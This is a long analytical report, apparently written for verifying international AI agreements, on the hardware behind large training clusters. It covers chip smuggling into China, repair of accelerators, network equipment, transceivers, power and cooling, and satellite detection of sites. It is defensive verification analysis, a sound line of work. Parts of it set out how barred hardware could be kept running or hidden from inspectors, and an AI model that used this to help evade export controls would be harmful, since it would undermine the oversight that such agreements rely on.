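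Repair work includes testing software, fixing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per accelerator. A large American buyer paid about $190,000 for an H100 server at the time, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). That is roughly $24,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, so a repair costs 6 to 12 percent as much as a replacement.

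Sources in the investigation said that an accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 would need between 270 and 680 repairs a month. The larger firm alone could cover most of that range. The two firms together could handle repairs for about 17,000 to 42,000 accelerators. There were around ten other such firms.

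The firms' repair capacity doesn't show how many repairs succeed, however, and neither firm gave the share of accelerators it managed to save. If NVIDIA won't supply replacement parts for the processor itself, they must come from another accelerator. If a quarter of the faulty accelerators in the 16,384-accelerator cluster were beyond repair, the cluster would lose about 800 to 2,000 a year, or 5 to 12 percent, until new ones arrived. A large cluster can therefore run for years without official support, but it shrinks unless the owner keeps smuggling accelerators or bought plenty of spares.

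### The move from boards to racks

NVIDIA's rack-scale systems leave much less room for a trade in loose chips. In the current GB300 NVL72, as Cisco describes it, the parts that share one circuit board in an eight-module server are spread across 18 compute trays and nine switch trays.

Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the trays. Each Blackwell accelerator sends 900 GB/s, or 7,200 Gb/s, over NVLink and receives as much. One pair of copper wires carries 200 Gb/s in one direction, so each accelerator needs 36 pairs to send and 36 to receive. The rack's 72 accelerators therefore need 72 × 72 = 5,184 pairs, each in its own cable. Patel and colleagues calculate that using optical transceivers instead of copper would have added about 20 kilowatts per rack and more than half a million dollars in parts.

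In the GB200, two accelerators and a processor are fixed to one board, so an owner can't move them to another server as separate modules. The board draws power from the tray, which draws it from a metal bar running down the rack. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #B200* cites a Taiwanese report that one faulty accelerator means replacing the whole board, because the chips are fixed to it. All of an accelerator's NVLink connections run to the back of the rack, so the accelerators in a lone compute tray have no NVLink path to the switches. The tray also needs liquid cooling. A skilled owner might get a lone tray to work as a small server, but it would lack the fast network that made it valuable.

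| | H100 server | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on one fast network | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| NVSwitch chips | 4, on the baseboard | 18, in nine trays | 36, in nine trays |
| Connections between them | Circuit board | 5,184 copper cables | About as many copper cables |
| Accelerators per removable unit | 1 | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Power | About 10 kW | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |
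| Cooling of the compute trays | Air | 85% liquid, 15% air | Liquid |

NVIDIA controls more of the design in Vera Rubin than in earlier systems. Chu and colleagues report that customers can change only three parts of the compute tray, those for outside networking, power delivery and management. NVIDIA also removed the cables inside the tray, which were often damaged during assembly, and says this cuts assembly time from two hours to five minutes. Simpler assembly helps anyone who has the correct parts, but NVIDIA's closer control of the design leaves fewer independent companies that could supply a missing one.

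Most Blackwell accelerators now go into racks, so a growing share of the world's supply never exists as loose modules. But NVIDIA also offers Rubin on an eight-module baseboard with four switch chips, which works with ordinary x86 hosts. Barred buyers who prefer boards and servers will still have a current product to look for, though a smaller share of output will suit them.

### Whole racks in China

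*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in The Business Times, reports that a GB300 rack has turned up in Shanghai. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once argued that the racks were too big to smuggle. A standard GB300 rack is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to the same article.

Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) and gave the rack's serial number in documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). A second company listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the same data centre when it borrowed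 money in late 2025, before the United States began to consider H200 exports to China case by case.

How the rack got there is unclear. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said it sent racks to Malaysia with official permission. That account is consistent with diversion after a legal sale, in which case a valid export licence for one country would give little assurance about where a rack ends up.

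The serial number makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous dealer's offer. The database confirms that Gigabyte built such a rack, but the evidence that it is in Shanghai comes only from the borrower's own paperwork. The filings don't show how well the rack works. The loan is four and a half times the $3.1 million that a large American buyer paid for a GB200 rack in 2025, so either the lender had other security or the rack is worth several times more in China.

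An earlier Financial Times investigation, from 2025, also found GB200 systems for sale on China's black market, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight*.

Weight is a weaker obstacle than Huang suggested. An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, or 16 per accelerator. A GB300 rack weighs 1,500 kilograms but holds the equivalent of about 180 H100s, or roughly eight kilograms per H100 equivalent. A smuggler using GB300 racks instead of H100 servers would therefore transport about half the weight for the same computing capacity, although each rack would be much harder to handle and hide.

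A rack needs no separate boards or hosts, but it places more demands on the building. Cisco's design connects the rack's controllers to the building's management system, so that a leak can trigger a cut in power and coolant. One rack appears in a loan document, but a large cluster of 16,384 accelerators would take 228, and there is no public evidence of that many at one Chinese site.

### How missing parts show

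A cluster with too few boards, hosts or spares usually keeps running, but with fewer working servers than its chip count suggests. The simplest sign is a low yield of complete machines. If each accelerator has a 99 percent chance of working, the chance that all eight in a server work is 0.99⁸, or 92 percent, so about 158 of 2,048 servers would have at least one dead accelerator. For a rack of 72, the chance that all of them work is about 48 percent.

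The owner of modules can recover most of that loss by combining the working ones into complete servers. If 99 percent of 16,384 modules worked, they would fill 2,027 servers. This requires sound baseboards and someone who can move modules without damaging them. In a rack, a dead chip takes at least one good accelerator and a processor out of service until a replacement board arrives. NVIDIA's software lets an operator limit the loss by excluding a faulty accelerator, but a server with seven may be unusable for a training job planned for groups of eight.

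A lack of spare parts takes longer to show. An inspector might find servers stripped of modules to keep others running, or a growing stock of unrepaired machines. Regular shipments to independent repair shops are another sign, especially if the owner claims to have legal hardware under warranty. At a site licensed for H200s, orders for far more spare boards than the declared servers need would be worth questioning, because the H100 uses the same module format.

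Unstable links are harder to see from outside. An accelerator may pass a test on its own and then lose its connection under load, which stops every other accelerator in the job. Each rack has 5,184 cables, so even if only one cable in 10,000 were faulty, about 40 percent of racks would have at least one faulty cable. Inspectors with access to the machines can use the error records from NVIDIA's monitoring software to check whether the same links keep failing and how often jobs restart.

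None of these signs proves that hardware is smuggled. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper connections in GB200 racks were still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for finding faults were inadequate. Even the leading laboratories and cloud companies had not yet completed a large training run on these racks. Those companies had help from NVIDIA's engineers and now run very large Blackwell clusters. An illicit owner can use the improved software from that work, but still has to find replacements for boards and cables that fail.

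## Switches, network adapters and optical transceivers

A buyer with 2,048 working H100 servers still needs about 1,280 switches and 49,000 transceivers to connect them at full bandwidth, plus 16,384 network adapters if the servers came without them. Chinese firms make switches and transceivers in large numbers but are weaker in adapters and in some of the chips inside transceivers.

### InfiniBand and Ethernet

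NVIDIA is in effect the only supplier of InfiniBand equipment. It bought Mellanox, the main InfiniBand supplier, in 2020, and now sells the switches, the chips inside them, the adapters and the management software. Anyone buying new InfiniBand switches has to get them from NVIDIA or one of its resellers.

Ethernet is an open standard. Arista, Cisco, HPE and many others sell Ethernet switches for data centres, and Taiwanese manufacturers build unbranded ones. Many of these companies buy their switch chips from Broadcom, while NVIDIA, Marvell and Cisco make their own.

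Many builders preferred InfiniBand for early AI clusters because it doesn't lose data when the network is congested. An InfiniBand switch sends data only when the next switch has room for it. An ordinary Ethernet switch discards data when its memory fills up, and the sender has to transmit it again while the other accelerators wait. Engineers have since adapted Ethernet for AI clusters by using a protocol called RoCE, which lets an adapter write directly into another machine's memory, and by tuning switches and adapters to slow or reroute traffic before a switch has to discard any.

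xAI's Colossus is the best-known test of Ethernet at scale. According to Tom's Hardware, its first 100,000 accelerators used NVIDIA's SN5600 switches, which contain NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 chip, and BlueField-3 adapters. The network sustained 95 percent data throughput, and xAI began training 19 days after the first hardware arrived. The throughput figure comes from NVIDIA, which also said that traditional Ethernet would struggle at this size. Colossus therefore shows that Ethernet can serve 100,000 accelerators when one company supplies both the switches and the adapters and tunes them to each other. It is weaker evidence for a network that a buyer pieces together from several sellers.

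According to its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta trained the largest of them on up to 16,000 H100s connected by Ethernet. That is almost exactly the size of the larger example cluster. Some of the switches came from Arista and others were Meta's own design, and all of them used Broadcom chips. Meta has excellent network engineers, though, and a less experienced owner might take much longer to get the same equipment working well.

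A buyer of complete H100 servers may not need new adapters to use Ethernet, because many versions of the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's standard adapter for that generation, support both InfiniBand and Ethernet.

### Switch chips

The capacity of a switch's chip limits how many ports the switch can have. A switch with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s needs a chip that can forward 64 × 400 = 25,600 Gb/s, or 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s). The table shows how many single-chip switches a full-bandwidth network would need to connect 16,384 accelerators with one 400 Gb/s link each.

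| Switch chip | Network | Capacity | Ports at 400 Gb/s | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Quantum-2 | InfiniBand | 25.6 Tb/s | 64 | 1,280 |
| Centec's 25.6 Tb/s chip | Ethernet | 25.6 Tb/s | 64 | 1,280 |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-4 or Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | Ethernet | 51.2 Tb/s | 128 | 640 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Ethernet | 102.4 Tb/s | 256 | 192 |

Centec, based in Suzhou, is the best-known Chinese firm that sells switch chips to other manufacturers. Its 25.6 Tb/s chip, which it was offering customers for testing by 2024, is two generations behind Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which began shipping in 2025. A network built with Centec's chip would need almost seven times as many switches as one built with the Tomahawk 6, and a third layer of cables. It would cost more and use more power, but each accelerator would still get its full 400 Gb/s. NVIDIA's design for 16,384 H200s also uses 25.6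 Tb/s switches.

Huawei and the telecommunications company ZTE design switch chips for their own products. H3C and Ruijie, two other large Chinese switch makers, have used Broadcom chips in their fastest models, so they would be more exposed than Huawei if Broadcom could no longer sell to them.

The technology site BestHub describes a Huawei CloudEngine switch with 768 ports of 400 Gb/s, or 307 Tb/s in total. A switch of this type is a large chassis with many chips on removable cards, so the total doesn't show how fast each chip is. With 384 ports facing the servers and 384 facing the spine, about 67 of these chassis could connect 16,384 accelerators in two layers, using a third fewer transceivers than NVIDIA's three-layer design. An inspector looking for the 1,280 switches in NVIDIA's design might miss such a network.

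Broadcom's first 25.6 Tb/s switch chip used a 7-nanometre process. The Chinese factories that could make a comparable Chinese-designed chip also make AI accelerators, which are in short supply. But a cluster needs few switch chips. A standard wafer holds roughly 70 chips of the largest size, so even if half were defective, 1,280 chips would take only about 37 wafers.

A Chinese buyer can therefore probably get the switches it needs. A country with no suppliers of its own can order from Chinese, American or Taiwanese companies, and needs only one of them to agree. A country cheating on an agreement that both the United States and China enforced would have far fewer sellers to choose from, but it might already have switches in its data centres, because Ethernet switches have many ordinary uses.

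### Network adapters

A buyer of H100 baseboards or loose modules usually has to find network adapters separately. NVIDIA, Broadcom and AMD all sell 400 Gb/s adapters, and each designs the main chip on its own cards. NVIDIA's communication software can work with other companies' adapters, but a good substitute for an NVIDIA adapter also has to read an accelerator's memory directly. Otherwise, data must first pass through the host server's memory, which delays every exchange.

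Chinese firms have less to offer in network adapters than in switches. Several start-ups have sold adapters that run at up to 200 Gb/s, half the speed of the usual H100 adapter. Sugon, a computer maker on the US Entity List, made the strongest announcement in December 2025, when it presented an InfiniBand-like network called scaleFabric. Sugon described a 400 Gb/s adapter and a switch chip of its own design, intended for clusters of Chinese accelerators. The performance figures come from Sugon itself, and there is no well-documented case of anyone using the adapter in a large cluster of NVIDIA chips.

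Huawei builds the network connection into its Ascend accelerators, so a working Ascend cluster doesn't prove that a Chinese company can supply a good separate network card for an NVIDIA server.

For a Chinese buyer of bare H100 boards, adapters may therefore be the part of the network that depends most on foreign companies. The same is true of a country with no domestic suppliers, though it can try several American firms and their distributors. A country hiding from both American and Chinese enforcement would find a large order of fast adapters harder to explain than a large order of switches, because ordinary servers seldom need 400 Gb/s each. Training clusters usually have one such adapter per accelerator, so an inspector could learn more about the size of a planned cluster from an order for 16,000 adapters than from an order for 1,000 switches.

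### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, is the clearest evidence that a Chinese company can build a large, very fast network. It connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators in one scale-up network, while NVIDIA's rack connects 72 chips. An Ascend 910C is much weaker than an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so Huawei compensated by connecting more chips. They occupy too many cabinets for copper cable, so Huawei used only optical links, with 14 transceivers per chip, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

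Fourteen transceivers for each of the CloudMatrix's 384 chips makes 5,376. BestHub adds 1,536 for the scale-out network that joins one CloudMatrix to others, for a total of 6,912, matching the number in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The scale-out network has four transceivers per accelerator, equivalent to the two per accelerator in NVIDIA's B200 cluster because NVIDIA's modules have two ports each. The other 14 per accelerator carry the traffic that copper carries inside an NVIDIA rack.

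The sources differ on link speed. Tom's Hardware rates every transceiver at 800 Gb/s, while BestHub gives 400 Gb/s for those in the scale-out network. Each link has a transceiver at each end, so 14 transceivers make seven links per chip. At 400 Gb/s, those links would carry 350 GB/s in each direction, somewhat less than an H100's NVLink. At 800 Gb/s, they would carry 700 GB/s, closer to Blackwell's 900 GB/s. Either speed is far above an ordinary scale-out network's.

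Huawei's whole CloudMatrix system performs 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, about as much as 303 H100s and roughly 1.7 times as much as NVIDIA's GB200 rack. (Tom's Hardware reports "166% higher", but its energy-efficiency comparison works only if the figure is 166 percent *of* NVIDIA's.) CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts and the NVIDIA rack 145, so CloudMatrix needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same computing.

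CloudMatrix's power disadvantage is smaller when compared with an H100 cluster. It uses about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the 100,000-chip cluster that Patel and Nishball described would use about 1.5. The optics probably account for a minor part of CloudMatrix's demand. If each transceiver draws 5 to 10 watts, all 6,912 draw 35 to 69 kilowatts, or 6 to 12 percent of the total. The accelerators and their servers use most of the rest, so someone who used a Chinese network with smuggled NVIDIA chips would avoid much of the extra power use.

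The scale-out network uses Ethernet switches and pluggable transceivers, which could also connect NVIDIA servers. But the scale-up links use Huawei's own protocol and can't replace NVLink between NVIDIA accelerators.

Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* reports that Huawei had already deployed hundreds of its Atlas 900 systems, the hardware that CloudMatrix runs on. Even 200 systems with all 384 chips each would contain about 77,000 accelerators and 1.4 million transceivers.

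Its much larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 accelerators in 128 cabinets, with another 32 cabinets for communication equipment, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Optical links again connect the servers. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* gives a total bandwidth of 16.3 million gigabytes per second, or about 2,000 GB/s per chip. If Huawei counts both directions, as NVIDIA does for NVLink, that is slightly more than a Blackwell chip has. But the full system delivers only 8 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, about as much as 4,000 H100s or 22 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks.

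Huawei planned to release the Atlas 950 in the last quarter of 2026, together with a SuperCluster of 64 of them. Converge Digest reports that the SuperCluster would contain more than 520,000 accelerators. By the same arithmetic, it would equal about 265,000 H100s, or 18 percent of Colossus 2. Until a customer runs one at full size, the plan is evidence only of what Huawei thinks its network can support. Huawei will probably run short of accelerators for such clusters before it runs short of switches.

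Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* notes that Huawei has published the specification for UnifiedBus 2.0, the protocol that joins the chips. Other companies may therefore be able to build compatible equipment. Techzine reports that Huawei is also bringing the Atlas 950 to Europe, so a country with no network industry could ask Huawei for a complete system as well as for switches, if China permits the sale.

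### What an optical transceiver contains

A transceiver is about the size of a finger. It contains a laser, a modulator that varies the light to represent data, and a detector for incoming light. Its housing carries away heat and holds the fibre connector.

Most fast transceivers also contain a digital signal processor, or DSP, which corrects the distortion that signals pick up on the way. Chinese makers buy these chips from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent, also American, and from Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. The market research firm Cignal AI (2026) also finds that most high-end lasers come from outside China.

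China's strength in optical transceivers is assembly. Workers or machines have to align the fibre with tiny optical components, then seal and test the module, millions of times with few failures. TrendForce figures reported by I-Connect007 put the Chinese share at about 56 percent of manufacturing capacity, while Counterpoint puts it at nearly two-thirds of units. Seven of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese, according to Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026), which cites the research firm LightCounting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) counts eight.

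Zhongji Innolight is by far the largest supplier of optical transceivers. Cignal AI puts its revenue from data-centre optics at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 34 percent of the world total, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Eoptolink, also Chinese, came second with $1.1 billion. Counterpoint puts Innolight's share of 2025 revenue from finished modules at 27 percent, followed by Coherent with 17 percent. Cignal AI and Counterpoint measure different periods and products, so their figures don't necessarily conflict.

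In principle, the United States could restrict transceiver production in China by stopping sales of DSPs and lasers. This would hurt Innolight and Eoptolink badly, because their highest-volume products depend on these parts. It would be less certain to stop a single cluster. The CloudMatrix transceivers are linear pluggable optics, which have no DSP of their own and leave more of the signal correction to the chips at either end of the link. These transceivers are harder to get working reliably with equipment from several makers, but Huawei has shown that they can serve a large system when one company designs the whole network. Chinese firms such as Yuanjie also make some of the simpler lasers that newer transceiver designs use.

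China could also use its position against the United States. Cignal AI says China supplies much of the packaging and many small components even for transceivers made elsewhere. China's controls on rare-earth exports could leave Western makers short of optical isolators, which keep reflected light out of the laser. Neither country can easily make these products at scale without the other. If both enforced an agreement, they could cut a cheating country off from nearly all new production.

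### The American plan to bar Chinese transceivers

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers. Officials feared that China could use the devices to steal data, plant malicious software or disrupt data centres. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 percent the next day, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

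Cignal AI thinks the security case is weak. A transceiver has no storage or outside management connection of its own, and many large operators encrypt the traffic anyway.

The FCC would probably act through its Covered List, a register of communications products that the government considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and products on the list can't get it. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that models authorised before a change to the list stay legal, while any new version needs a new authorisation. The restriction could tighten quickly, because makers often revise their transceivers to cut costs or replace scarce parts.

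By mid-November the FCC had not issued the ban. In September it tightened its rules on devices that contain certain components from listed companies, but the new rules did not cover Chinese transceivers (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle*). In the same month, members of Congress from both parties introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026) reports that Microsoft and others lobbied against a ban, arguing that it would delay American data centres. Officials were considering a ban that would start with 3.2 Tb/s transceivers. Production of those won't grow much before 2028, so the ban would have little effect on the 400 and 800 Gb/s modules in today's clusters.

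A U.S. import ban on Chinese transceivers wouldn't stop a covert buyer abroad from getting them. If the ban covered current models, it could even make them easier to get outside the United States, because Innolight does more than 60 percent of its business with large American cloud companies and would need new customers for that output.

The plan also shows how hard it is to say where a transceiver comes from. Innolight has factories in South-East Asia and uses the brand TeraHop outside China. Cignal AI asks whether a module is Chinese if TeraHop sells it, Malaysian workers assemble it, and its main chips are American, or if Cisco puts its own label on a module that Innolight made. Techstrong IT adds that components can pass through several distributors and subsidiaries before reaching a data centre. A Western label on a transceiver therefore doesn't prove that the Western company made it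 or knows who bought it. The serial number and the actual manufacturer's records are better evidence for an inspector.

### Whether ordinary demand would hide a large order

The 49,000 transceivers for the 16,384-accelerator example are a very small order on the world market. Cignal AI (2026) counted more than 42 million modules of 400 Gb/s or faster shipped in 2025, or about 49,000 every ten hours. Shipments rose to nearly 20 million in a single quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market*. At that rate, the industry ships 49,000 in a little over five hours, and the roughly 98,000 needed for the two-plane design in less than half a day.

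The order would also be small in dollar terms. The average price was about $385 per module, based on all data-centre optics revenue in the first quarter and those 20 million modules. At that price, 49,000 modules would cost about $19 million, less than one percent of Innolight's revenue for the quarter. The fastest modules cost more than average, but the order's size would still give the supplier little reason to single it out.

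The example cluster's order would be easier to notice against demand inside China alone. Counterpoint reports that Chinese cloud companies mostly use 100 and 400 Gb/s transceivers, and that leading Chinese makers earn more than 90 percent of their revenue from the faster types abroad. Cignal AI's 2025 count includes about 21 million 800 Gb/s modules, roughly half the total. If Chinese firms made two-thirds of those and sold a tenth of their output at home, Chinese buyers got about 1.4 million. The order would be between three and four percent of that. This rough calculation suggests that the order would still be unremarkable in China, especially now that Huawei's systems use so many transceivers. Seven CloudMatrix 384s need about as many as the whole example cluster.

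In a country with few large data centres, the same order could exceed every other purchase of fast transceivers that year. An inspector should therefore compare it with the buyer's known business and the country's total imports rather than with the world market. The most useful things to check are how many servers the buyer has declared, how fast their adapters run, and whether they need that many transceivers. An order that ordinary cloud computing could explain may not make sense if the buyer's servers have no ports fast enough for the transceivers.

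A shortage also makes new buyers easier to notice. Large customers have signed long-term agreements to secure their supply, according to I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026*. A buyer without one may have to wait or approach several sellers, which would leave more records. But the shortage has pushed buyers towards less familiar suppliers. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* reports that cloud builders are moving from two or three suppliers to five to seven, so an inspector who asked only Innolight and Eoptolink for their sales records could miss much of the trade.

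If an international agreement stopped the construction of large training clusters, sales of fast transceivers would fall, because AI data centres account for most of the demand. A new order for 49,000 would then stand out much more than it does now. The tens of millions already in use would be harder to track, because they are small and removable and nobody keeps a register of them. If a country had built large data centres before joining the agreement, inspectors would need to account for the transceivers it removed from closed or shrinking sites as well as any it bought.

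## Power and cooling equipment, and what a site gives away

Transformers and cooling towers are bulky, take months or years to arrive and usually stand outdoors, so they are easier for an outsider to spot than a crate of transceivers. They are also the parts of a cluster least specific to AI.

### From the grid to the chip

A large site usually takes electricity from the grid at high voltage, often 100,000 volts or more. A transformer in the site's substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the power among circuits and cuts off any that fail. Smaller transformers beside the building lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start. Distribution units deliver power to the racks, where power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and circuits beside each accelerator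 lower the voltage to about one volt.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. In an air-cooled server, fans blow the heat into the room, and air handlers pass it to a water or refrigerant loop. In a liquid-cooled rack, pumps push coolant through metal plates on the chips, and a coolant distribution unit transfers the heat to the building's water. The heat then leaves through chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or through cooling towers, which evaporate water.

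A training cluster can restart from a saved copy of the model after a power cut, so it may need less backup power than a bank's data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that generators at the largest AI sites increasingly fall well short of peak demand. An inspector who estimates a cluster's size from its generators could therefore underestimate it.

### The load of the example cluster

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power demand of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the cluster of 16,384 would need roughly 20 megawatts (16,384 × 1.2 = 19,661 kilowatts).

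That covers little more than the servers. At 1.275 kilowatts per accelerator, the servers draw 20.9 megawatts at full load. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 23.8 megawatts. To include cooling and electrical losses, it multiplies that total by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies or 1.4 for other owners, so the whole site would need 29 to 33 megawatts at peak.

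Newer racks use more power per chip but less for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's figures for three of the largest sites with NVIDIA's newer chips work out to about 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.45 for the H100 cluster. The table uses these rates and assumes that Huawei's chips need 2.5 times as much power as Blackwell for the same capacity, as they do at Horinger.

| Cluster | Computing equipment | Whole site |
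|---|---|---|
| 1,016 H100s | 1.5 MW | about 2 MW |
| 16,384 H100s | 24 MW | 29–33 MW |
| The same capacity in Blackwell chips (about 6,600) | 14 MW | 16–19 MW |
| The same capacity in Huawei chips | 34 MW | 41–48 MW |
| 16,384 Blackwell chips | 34 MW | 41–48 MW |

Smuggled NVIDIA chips make a Chinese site more capable, and also less conspicuous because they need less power than Huawei's chips. For the same training run, smuggled Blackwell chips would need less than half the power that Huawei's would, and smuggled H100s would need about 70 percent of it.

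Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, which would halve the power needed for a fixed task every 18 months. The improvement from H100 clusters to Blackwell sites was slower, at about 1.75 times over roughly two years. At either rate, a cluster will need more computing capacity in later years to reach the same power limit.

### Delivery times and makers

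Transformers are scarce. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports waits of three to five years for the biggest units and a US average near 128 weeks. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives the same average for the second quarter of 2025, so the figure is older than it looks. It also gives a wait of 44 weeks for switchgear, and some switchgear suppliers have committed their output through 2028. In May 2026 pv magazine (2026) relayed an estimate of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.

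Rystad's 12-month figure is probably the best guide for the example cluster, because a site of about 30 megawatts needs only one or two medium-sized transformers, while the biggest units carry several hundred megawatts. A single component can still delay an order. The trade journalist Sonal Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing.

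The shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect US supplies of transformers and related equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) adds that data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the gap, and that a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25 percent. Manufacturers have struggled to expand as fast as demand (Gordon, 2026, *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*), though Rystad expects new factories with a capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes in 2026. That is enough for several thousand transformers a year of the size this cluster needs.

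The main makers of large transformers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung, and China's TBEA and China XD. Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens and Eaton are among the leaders in switchgear, and China also has large producers, such as Chint. China has about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, according to a widely repeated estimate. That figure is only a rough guide because much of the capacity serves China's own grid, but Chinese buyers don't depend on imports for this equipment. A country with no suppliers of its own can try manufacturers in at least half a dozen others, and its main problem is likely to be the wait for delivery.

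The wait mostly affects new sites. A factory or older data centre may already have a large enough power connection, so the lack of a transformer order doesn't mean that a cluster is years away.

### Whether any of it is specific to AI

Most of the power and cooling equipment in an AI cluster also has other uses. POWER Magazine reports that data centres, factories and vehicle-charging networks compete for the same three-phase transformers, the kind that stand on a concrete pad outside a building. Utilities need larger transformers for homes and power stations. Hospitals and hotels also buy chillers and backup generators.

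AI's share of the market is growing fast, however. The equipment maker Hubbell says data centres' purchases of electrical equipment have risen 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Wood Mackenzie expects US data centres to spend $65 billion a year on such equipment by 2030, up from $20 billion (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). In its faster scenarios, data centres would make up as much as 40 percent of the US market, compared with less than 2 percent in 2020 (Invezz, 2026, *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030*). Even then, other customers would buy most of the equipment. If an agreement stopped the construction of AI data centres, transformers, unlike fast transceivers, would still sell in large numbers, so one more order would attract little attention.

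The equipment closest to the chips is better evidence of what a site is for. Few buyers outside AI and scientific supercomputing need to remove 120 kilowatts or more from a single rack, so an order for coolant distribution units, cold plates and matching power shelves on that scale is good reason to ask what the racks will hold. A site without such orders could still hold smuggled H100s, because H100 servers can be air-cooled.

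### What satellites can see

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful of these because its size depends on the heat inside. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from its dimensions and fans, and uses the total to estimate how much power the computers draw.

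At a Google site in Omaha, for instance, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Each tower could remove about 30 megawatts of heat, so one might cool the entire example cluster of 16,384 accelerators.

The method is less accurate when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Where Epoch AI had other estimates for comparison, its model's results were 77 to 118 percent of those estimates, but it had used some of the same data to tune the model.

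Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, partly because of how facilities are cooled. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents can be as small as 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers beside it look out of place. A one-megawatt site usually uses an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

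Koopmanschap and Barten's direct evidence is one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a thin basis for the word "reliably". Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a whole country for one, and the hit rate doesn't show how many factories the classifier would mistake for data centres. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis, and that they can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

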